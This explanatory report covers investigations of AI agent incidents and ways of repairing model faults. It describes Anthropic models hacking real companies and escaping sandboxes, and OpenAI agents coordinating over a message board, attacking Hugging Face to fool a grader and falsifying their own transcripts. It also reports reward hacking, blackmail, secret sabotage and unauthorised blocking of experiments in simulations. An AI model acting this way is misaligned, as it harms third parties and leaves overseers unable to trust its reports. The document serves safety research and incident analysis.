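These results overturned much of the July account. Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence when shown it out of context, but during the run it carried on even when it acknowledged that the internet might be real. The research model's decision to stop had seemed a sign of progress, but most replays didn't repeat it. Opus 4.7 had looked worst because it knowingly attacked a real company, but it responded to clear signs that it lacked permission. Anthropic now considers the Mythos 5 incident the most worrying, and accepts that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

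Anthropic calls the misconfiguration the proximate cause of the incidents and thinks none of them would have happened if the exercises had been sealed off as intended. The July account was right about this, but wrong in describing the models' behaviour as mostly a reasonable response to the misconfiguration.

A premature diagnosis can influence policy before anyone corrects it. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic wrote to Congress attributing the incidents to the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Calvin says the company later walked this back.

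Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than resampling or activation readings. Its reason is that researchers have the most experience interpreting them, while the other methods depend more on how researchers apply them. This is surprising because the July mistake was based mainly on written reasoning, and resampling did much to correct it. Anthropic's preference is consistent with that history if it trusts a chain of thought as a record of the arguments the model wrote out, without assuming that those arguments explain what the model did.

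Anthropic also used language models to sort thousands of passages and answers into categories, and its researchers could not check them all. It is therefore most confident in comparisons between conditions, including resampling experiments, because a consistently harsh or lenient grader affects both conditions. An exact figure such as 79% is less reliable than the large difference between the judgements in and out of context. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed, even when they had the same evidence, about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give the model's descriptions of itself.

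### Testing newer models

The researchers also replayed the recorded situations with other models. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package, it held back in only about 23% of replays, compared with about 85% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Opus 5. But Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the internal research model had begun attacking its neighbours. These tests are weak evidence of what the other models would have done from the start, because they covered a single turn and had those models continue another model's actions.

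Anthropic therefore also built simulated exercises in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In another set of tasks, which models could complete only by probing or breaking out of an isolated environment, Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, Mythos 5.1 in 0%, and an older model, Sonnet 4.6, in 70%.

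The absolute rates may be too high, because the AI system running the simulation tried to provoke misbehaviour. Whenever Mythos 5 caused severe harm in the simulation, it wrote that the whole environment was fake or that the people it met were bots or actors. This was true of the simulation but not of the incidents, and the researchers can't remove that difference.

Anthropic's tests before release did not predict the incidents. None of them included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added one, and is extending its tests to runs of thousands of turns.

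### The search through training

Anthropic then looked for what in training had caused the biased reasoning. It wrote 12 scenarios that tended to bring out the behaviour, ran each five times per model, and had a language model score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Claude models from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos 5 did better than these, at about 4, but worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, at about 2.4. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2.

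The researchers used checkpoints to see how the behaviour changed during reinforcement learning. Opus 5's average score fell from 4.4 early in this stage to 1.7 late in it, while Mythos 5.1 scored below 2 throughout. The training apparently reduced the fault, even though Anthropic was not tracking it at the time.

Anthropic also searched its training records for examples of the behaviour. Roughly 2% to 4% of practice tasks showed a mild form, in which the model recognised a rule and then gave a reason not to follow it, most often that the tests wouldn't check. For Mythos 5, the rate fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late in training. Anthropic concludes that the training wasn't obviously rewarding the behaviour. But it isn't clear that the mild form is closely related to the severe one, and the mix of tasks differed between models.

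The tasks most similar to the incident were a smaller group, about 0.025% of Mythos 5's total, in which the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Most involved using websites or computer applications. Faults in some tasks had made the intended solution unavailable, and Mythos 5 would then, for example, guess passwords or invent credit card details. In one task, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in "a sandbox anyway".

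The websites in these tasks really were simulated. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This could plausibly explain what Mythos 5 did on the real internet, but the evidence is mixed. This behaviour became rarer as Mythos 5 trained, but remained more common than in most other recent models.

The strongest evidence came from retraining part of the model. Anthropic had prepared some tasks in which a legitimate obstacle made success impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with early examples of these tasks and another without. It released the version trained without them, which employees found much more usable and which had done only slightly worse in alignment tests.

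After the incidents, the researchers returned to a checkpoint from midway through reinforcement learning and trained a new version with a wider range of such tasks. The average score for biased reasoning, where lower is better, was about 5.2 for the checkpoint, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the new version. Anthropic now regards leaving the tasks out as a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 worse. The experiment shows that more of this training would have reduced the fault, but not how the fault arose.

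A second retraining experiment showed one way similar faults can arise. Anthropic reported in August that researchers had trained an Opus model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the assigned work. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems in ways that the production models did not. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking explains much of the difference between its models, but the experiment doesn't establish that reward hacking caused Mythos 5's behaviour. After the full investigation, Anthropic reported no definitive root cause.

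Anthropic had been more successful in February 2026, when it had a clearer sign to follow. During training, Mythos Preview began addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic traced the habit to other tasks whose instructions did include a reviewer. It went back three days to a checkpoint that predated the habit, changed the tasks and resumed training.

### METR's investigation

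METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wants independent researchers to investigate such incidents or at least review the investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks the researchers should ask what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Anthropic has partly answered the first question for its own incidents, but not the second.

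Anthropic engaged METR to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. METR has since published two reports on Anthropic, but both are on other subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The other report, dated 5 November, examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

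## What investigators outside the company can inspect and rerun

Anthropic could rerun Mythos 5, read its activations and retrain it from a checkpoint because it owned the model. Researchers outside a company have only the access the company grants them. The most detailed public example is the summer 2026 investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

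### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages on a server the agents used to install software. Other agents found the messages and replied.

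By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to obtain the hidden text, but they wrongly assumed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Many then searched for ways to deceive the grader, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the grader worked. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which the investigators call HPIM. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

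### What OpenAI let the investigators examine

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws mainly on a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI gave them more data several times when they asked.

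The investigators could not run HPIM. OpenAI told them that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it. They list no activations among their data, though they don't say that OpenAI refused to provide any. Without the weights, they couldn't have recomputed the activations from the transcripts. They had access to Sol, but they describe using it to analyse the records and mention no attempt to replay the incident with it.

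For the model that did most of the hacking, the outside investigators worked from a written record, much as air accident investigators work from a flight recorder. They had none of the advantages that Belrose, Pope and Olah describe.

Restricting a model that has just broken into another company is a sensible precaution. Anyone with the key can decrypt the weights, so the restriction doesn't destroy evidence the way melting down an aircraft's wreckage would. According to a reporter's notes in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the deactivation as permanent. Investigators could still run the model in a sealed environment years from now, but only if OpenAI keeps the weights.

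Without the model, the investigators could learn little about what caused the agents to attack. They had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. The analysts found that 97 showed interest in the grader and 21 in helping other agents (some showed both). Nobody checked these classifications in detail, and they describe only what the agents wrote. Anthropic based its July account of Mythos 5 on the same kind of evidence, and its replays later overturned much of that account. One OpenAI agent wrote that the attack was outside its task, but that the task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. With access to HPIM, the investigators could have restarted that agent without its peers' messages and seen whether it still attacked.

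OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions, none of which concerned how the behaviour arose in training. This excluded an obvious lead from OpenAI's technical report, which states that HPIM's agents trained while an earlier unintended message board was in use. An OpenAI researcher also told the outside team that training had taught agents to cooperate with one another in certain cases. Either could have contributed to the behaviour.

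The agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but that was also out of scope. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thinks that episode is probably more important for judging the incident's severity and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem.

### Missing records

Crash investigators can identify missing pieces by comparing the wreckage with the aircraft's drawings, but nobody can tell from a folder of transcripts how many others exist. To check for missing transcripts, Wijk and colleagues picked messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one.

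On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could find the author of only three out of 15 sampled messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and could trace only a quarter of them. It then ran a broader search and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time the investigators traced 99 out of 100 messages to an agent, 93 of them to the exact action. With one miss in 100, the true share of traceable messages could be as low as about 95%, so the final collection was nearly complete, at least for agents that used the main board.

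Most of the transcripts still had gaps, and the investigators estimate that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some gaps came from resets of the computer environment, which erased the latest part of an agent's transcript and returned its memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. One agent found its own messages and wrote that it didn't remember sending them. Even with the weights, nobody could recompute the activations for the missing parts, because the tokens are gone.

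Evidence from before the attack was scarcer. OpenAI replaced the server on 6 July, after agents had taken control of it, and told the investigators that this erased all earlier messages. But OpenAI also reports that it preserved the old server's storage, so it is unclear whether those messages survive. The investigators saw one transcript from before the replacement.

Unlike a flight recorder, the transcripts gave no times for individual actions, only approximate start and end times for each run. OpenAI said that reconstructing the times would take too long and too much computing, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To check the method, they hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from those around it. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But most of these tests were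 in stretches with many known times, and the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. The method is accurate enough for a chronology of the attack, but often not for deciding which of two agents acted first.

### Records that the agents falsified

Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent can tamper with the record of its own actions. Agents had deliberately falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts (more than 7%), so those transcripts didn't match what had happened on the computer. The investigators discovered this only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed it.

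Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. The agents wanted to fool the grader they had imagined, and rarely wrote about deceiving people. The investigators can't rule out subtler falsification, which would be harder to detect. They argue that if agents had learned to erase all evidence of tampering, some transcripts would probably show intermediate attempts, and they found none. This is reassuring, but their search missed some cases they knew about, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

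Investigators with the model's weights could still recompute its activations from a transcript that contains false results, because the model read those same results. But the transcript is poor evidence of what the agent did to other computers, so investigators would also need logs that the agent couldn't reach, such as those of the company it attacked.

The message board might not be intact. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that held it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed, and they consider it unlikely that anyone altered the board in an important way.

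### Why AI did most of the reading

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged only 2 million, the set would contain 2.6 billion, and one person reading eight hours every working day would need about 65 years to finish. The investigators therefore had agents based on Sol do most of the analysis. On the last visit, OpenAI let the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute. Over the six days, they used about $400,000 worth of free OpenAI credits, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages.

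The AI analysts made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators tried to check such claims by hand, but the agents' messages were hard to understand without a lot of context, and the analysts' reports were often hard to follow.

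The AI analysts also tended to accept the agents' view of events, and Wijk told reporters that their analysis was "very credulous". In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The analyst didn't make it clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made the incident sound too worrying, because the other agents on the board had approved the plan.

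Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had lied. A model from another company might have made different mistakes, which would have provided a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential transcripts.

The investigators think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also think they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. Their confidence varies with the type of finding. They could confirm that a message existed by looking it up, but a claim about what hundreds of agents usually intended depends much more on the AI analysts' judgement.

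### How air accident investigators differ

NTSB engineers listen to cockpit recordings and prepare the transcripts at the agency's own headquarters, according to Spokane Public Radio's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026). Wijk and colleagues could study the agents' logs only at OpenAI's offices.

Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, point out that the NTSB can also subpoena evidence and require companies to preserve it, whereas no federal agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate AI incidents (reported in Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*, 2026).

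The NTSB routinely asks manufacturers' engineers to help, but it remains independent because it decides what to investigate and writes its own conclusions. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI set the scope and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out in the text.

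The investigators also disclose their own conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with AI companies and doesn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. The investigators acknowledge that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

Air accident investigators also withhold some evidence, because federal law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit audio. In May 2026, the NTSB temporarily took its public files on thousands of investigations offline after people used AI to reconstruct cockpit audio from a crashed UPS cargo plane, working from published images of the sound. But Congress decided what the NTSB must withhold, whereas OpenAI decided for itself which details were too sensitive to publish. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that outsiders can examine AI companies'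 systems because they can already examine those of the nuclear and aviation industries, which also care about their intellectual property.

The outside team worked much faster than the NTSB. It published its report six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. More than six months after the UPS plane crashed in November 2025, *NTSB Temporarily Pulls Public Docket System* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the NTSB had held a hearing but had not yet determined a probable cause. The comparison favors the AI investigation, though, because that investigation left out the cause in training, OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's plans to prevent a recurrence.

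### Why both sides valued the arrangement

An OpenAI spokesperson called the collaboration "an important precedent for the industry" and said the company would use what it learned to better support future investigations. OpenAI says the assessment informed its own analysis, and that it published its findings because other developers will also need stronger safeguards. Platformer points out that OpenAI didn't have to make so much detail public.

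METR and Redwood also call the investigation an excellent precedent. They especially value having joined early, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. OpenAI responded to their criticisms by providing better data, and the set of transcripts they had grew from about 80 to about 1,300. Cotra said their view of the incident changed a lot over the six days, and that it was not until the last day that they understood the complex way the agents had organised themselves.

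OpenAI invited the investigators back, which greatly improved their report and supports the arrangement. But OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit, and a less cooperative company could have stopped there, which is a reason not to rely on the arrangement.

### What METR wants, and what the law requires

In July, METR described the access a full investigation would need. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. Ideally, they could also test the effect of removing parts of that data. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one to publish basic facts sooner. OpenAI provided interviews and nearly complete transcripts, but not the main model or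 its training data.

Confidential evidence can change an outsider's judgement even when nobody reruns a model. In its October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Claude models had been low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

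US law does little to guarantee such access. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, complains that reporting incidents like OpenAI's is still voluntary. Some states require developers to report safety incidents, but *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that their laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A company could therefore file its report on time and still delete the model. Several bills in Congress would create federal oversight, but none had become law by early December 2026. Altman has said that independent federal auditing "makes a lot of sense".

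Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has gone further by letting the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, if necessary with access to the source code. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never intended to release HPIM, so the Commission might have no right to examine it.

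## Whether a diagnosis leads to a repair that holds

Air accident investigators look for causes so that engineers can prevent the next crash. AI developers also have to turn a diagnosis into a repair, and the repair may not work or may cause a new fault.

Companies that develop self-driving cars have faced this problem for years. Many have relied on a version of fly-fix-fly, in which they drive on public roads and correct each problem that turns up. *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) lists three things a company would have to show before anyone could trust this method: its engineers have correctly diagnosed and fixed the root cause of essentially every failure, they have already seen most of the failures the car is likely to have, and their repairs have not introduced new faults.

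Koopman and his co-authors doubt that fly-fix-fly alone could meet these conditions. They think a diagnosis is especially hard to confirm when the repair involves retraining a machine-learning system. In their view, the method works best when the system was nearly perfect to begin with and the repairs barely change its design. A language model doesn't fit that description, but its developers can undo a bad change far more quickly than an aircraft manufacturer can.

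### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release was complete on Friday, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An airline has to modify its aircraft one at a time, whereas OpenAI could repair the model for all these users at once, though the faulty update had spread just as quickly.

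OpenAI didn't need a diagnosis to roll back the update. On 2 May, after the rollback, it could offer only an early assessment of the cause. The update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

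Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI later said that releasing the update was the wrong decision.

A rollback also avoids much of the risk that a repair will introduce a new fault, because people have already used the old version. But OpenAI had to give up whatever was good in the update. A rollback also helps only if the older version lacks the fault. Replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.7 would not have solved Anthropic's problem in 2026, because Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company too. And a developer cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded.

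After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. Developers can turn any recorded failure into such a test and run it on every later version. Koopman and colleagues warn of a limit that software testers call the pesticide paradox. If engineers keep fixing a system until it passes a set of tests, they have removed only the bugs those tests can find.

### Passing the replayed case and failing a similar one

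Anthropic ran into this limit when it tried to stop its models from blackmailing people in simulations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of about 10,000 generated transcripts in which the model faced a very similar temptation and resisted it. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts and tested it for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers in the training data also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

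A model that scores low on such a test may still misbehave in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like these, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of repair risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

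The researchers got better results after diagnosing the training cause. They considered whether Anthropic's safety training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, whether other parts of training had, or whether the safety training had left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training used conversations in which the model had no tools. When the model acted as an agent, it apparently reverted to behaviour learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Two observations support this explanation. The model misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, and its behaviour improved during reinforcement learning, which would be surprising if that training were the cause.

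The researchers then tried training data that didn't resemble the tests. In it, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this data reduced misbehaviour by the same amount as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit.

Developers can also make a repair more likely to hold by measuring the fault in several ways. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known faults in small open models. For each fault, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five tests, and the researchers kept another test hidden. The top-scoring method improved the hidden score for all ten faults. When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. The best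 method closed 26% of the gap between the original and perfect scores for sycophancy, the hardest fault to reduce, compared with 96% for reward hacking.

These faults were already well known, and tests for them existed. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had more trouble fixing a fault that appeared on public roads. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that US regulators opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus. Waymo found a software fault that contributed to such incidents. On 5 November it told the school district in Austin, Texas, that it had updated its software to resolve the issue, but five more violations followed. After another update on 17 November, Waymo again told the district that it had fixed the problem. According to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software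 after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025), Waymo received another citation on 1 December.

Waymo then issued a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. On 12 January 2026, another of its cars in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, states that the assistant wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past. The immediate mistake was a person's, although better driving software might have made the query unnecessary. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so Waymo could still be right that its updated cars handle such situations better than human drivers do.

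In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman says that training a car on a situation it has mishandled may not correct its behaviour. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one trained system handles the whole driving task. Engineers can build sophisticated behaviour this way with less design work, but they may struggle to find the training data that will remove an unwanted behaviour.

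### Kinds of failure nobody has seen yet

Even perfect repairs cover only the failures that developers know about. Suppose a developer has recorded 200 failures of an agent and sorted them into kinds, and 60 of those kinds have occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next failure will be of a new kind:

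P(new kind) ≈ n₁ / N = 60 / 200 = 30%

Here n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and N is the total number of failures. The formula works because each of the 200 failures, had it arrived last, would have been new only if no other failure was of the same kind, which is true of 60 of them.

The estimate stays at 30% however well the developer understands the known kinds of failure, but repairing those kinds makes failures rarer. If the 200 failures occurred in a million runs, perfect repairs would leave about 60 in the next million, a 70% reduction. Those 60 would all be of kinds that nobody had diagnosed.

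The formula assumes that failures are independent and that the agent keeps doing the same sort of work. If the developer gives it new tools, the true figure is probably higher than the estimate. The estimate also depends on what counts as one kind of failure. An agent might delete a folder called "old" and later overwrite a database called "temp". If both mistakes have the same cause, the investigator can count them as one kind, and one repair might prevent both. A good diagnosis can therefore lower the estimate by showing which failures share a cause.

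Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, calculate how much this grouping could help. In their simplified model, there are M equally common kinds of failure. Each round of use brings up one of them at random, and if developers haven't yet fixed it, they succeed with probability p. The expected number of rounds needed to fix them all is

T = (M / p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

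With 1,000 kinds and a 50% success rate, this comes to about 15,000 rounds. The first 500 kinds take only about 1,400 rounds, while the last one alone takes 2,000, because most rounds turn up a kind the developers have already fixed. If the failures instead fall into 100 groups of ten, and a successful repair fixes a whole group, the same formula applies with M = 100. Even if a group repair works only 25% of the time, fixing everything takes about 2,100 rounds.

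Chang, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are optimistic, because the model assumes that all failures are equally common and that no repair undoes an earlier one. It also assumes that the list of failures is finite. Koopman thinks the number of unusual situations on the road is effectively infinite, so a developer can only hope to catch enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable.

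New kinds of failure turned up after Anthropic reduced blackmail. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other misbehaviour in simulations of models from six companies, and found models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling transcripts and coaching people to disclose confidential information. In one scenario, the agent had objected to an experiment its team was about to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. No Claude model did so, but Claude Opus 4.6 openly blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20. The researchers had adjusted the scenario to bring out such behaviour, so these rates don't show how often it would happen in real use.

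### Side effects of a repair

An engineer who replaces a valve in an aircraft's rudder system doesn't expect the repair to affect the cabin lights. Retraining a neural network to fix a fault can affect unrelated behaviour, because it can change weights throughout the network and many of those weights also contribute to other behaviour. OpenAI's reversal of emergent misalignment was unusually successful, but some bad behaviours still did not quite return to their original levels.

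Small edits can have wide effects too. Quintin Pope, who had earlier co-written *AI is easy to control*, measured such effects with Thibodeau and other colleagues in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026). They made ten edits to the weights of Llama 3 8B, an open model, each meant to change a single fact. One language model compared answers from before and after the edits and described apparent differences. Another checked each description against new answers without being told which version had written them.

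The edited model often brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, apparently because some of the edits concerned places such as Tirana, Albania's capital. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard personality test, which measures only whether a model would answer yes or no, showed almost no change. The differences that passed the check were moderate. Given one answer from each version, the second model would typically have ranked them correctly 63% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

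In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured whether a repair works on similar cases and whether it affects harmless ones. For each model, they collected 50 prompts that had got it to give dangerous help. For each prompt, they produced 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless prompts with similar wording or structure. They then steered the model's activations towards refusal, using four methods that differ in how selectively they intervene. The table shows one result for each of four small models. The last column gives the change on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge.

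| Model and method | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts answered | Change on MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, AlphaSteer | 40% → 93% | 99% → 94% | −4.9 |
| Mistral 7B, AdaSteer | 32% → 77% | 99% → 96% | −11.9 |
| Llama 8B, CAST | 31% → 82% | 97% → 71% | −0.1 |
| Gemma 4B, AST | 18% → 87% | 99% → 28% | −17.2 |

After the Llama repair, the model's MMLU score barely changed, but it refused more than a quarter of the similar harmless prompts. The Mistral repair did a lot of damage to general knowledge while leaving responses to the similar prompts almost unchanged. A developer who checks for side effects in only one place can easily miss them.

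Repairs may do less damage in larger networks. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reports experiments that corrected one programming mistake at a time by changing a small number of neurons. On unrelated programming problems, a measure of how closely the model's code matched its earlier standard fell by 0.14% and 2.03% in the larger models, and by 4.11% in a small one. The same number of changed neurons is a larger share of a small network.

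Fixing one fault can also make another worse, so Chen and colleagues tested for all ten faults together when repairing an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. An AI agent tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the researchers' system rejected any set that significantly worsened one of the faults. The best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

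Koopman and his co-authors argue that a company relying only on road tests must start counting miles from zero after every repair, because the earlier miles tested a different system. Similarly, 3,000 agent runs without a failure are good evidence about the weights tested, but weaker evidence about the retrained version. Developers can repeat the runs quickly on many computers, which is much easier than driving the miles again, but they can't repeat the months of ordinary use in which customers discovered problems that no test covered.

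### The rewind-fix-check proposal

*V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”* (August 2026), a blog post from Foretellix, which makes testing tools for self-driving vehicles, proposes applying a method from chip design to the training of language models to make repairs more systematic. Manufacturers can rarely correct a chip after making it, so engineers first test the design thoroughly in simulation. They list the conditions that might matter and track which combinations their tests have covered.

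Developers would first return to the last checkpoint known to be free of the fault. They would then train the model on the general area of the problem, so that the repair covered more than the exact case that failed. Next they would test the model in a range of situations, grouped into "buckets" by features such as the task and who requested it. They would then put the model through reinforcement learning on long tasks, which might undo the repair, and check every bucket again. If the fault had returned, they would try to correct it at that stage. If that failed, they would go back to the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, improve the repair and repeat the training. Finally, they would decide whether the model was safe enough to release.

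AI companies already find failures, retrain and retest, as the post acknowledges. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled Mythos Preview back three days to remove its habit of writing to an imaginary reviewer. Foretellix's main addition is a map of situations, grouped into categories. Developers add new situations to the map when they find a failure, and they treat any untested category as a known risk. This addresses unseen failures more directly than waiting for them, but only if someone has thought of the right categories.

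The map could easily become too large to test. Six categories with ten options each would produce a million buckets. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in one bucket is below 1%, developers need about 300 runs without a failure, so testing every bucket would take 300 million runs. Developers would have to concentrate on the combinations that seemed most dangerous. *Coverage-Driven Alignment*, a fuller account of the method, notes that the map is more manageable for a system with a specific job, such as a medical AI or a delivery robot.

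Repeating reinforcement learning on a large model is also slow and expensive. Developers could save time by splitting training into shorter phases or by trying out a repair on a small set of added weights, but a repair that works in such a trial may not hold up after full training. Finding a clean checkpoint is difficult too. If the tests run on a checkpoint didn't cover the fault, developers could go back to a model that already had it.

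### Failures that nobody can replay

All these methods work only if someone notices the failure and can respond. If an AI system caused a catastrophe that killed everyone who could repair it, the saved checkpoints would be useless. A more ordinary problem is that failures go unnoticed. Anthropic could investigate Claude's break-ins long after they happened because it had kept the transcripts, but it first had to know what to search for.

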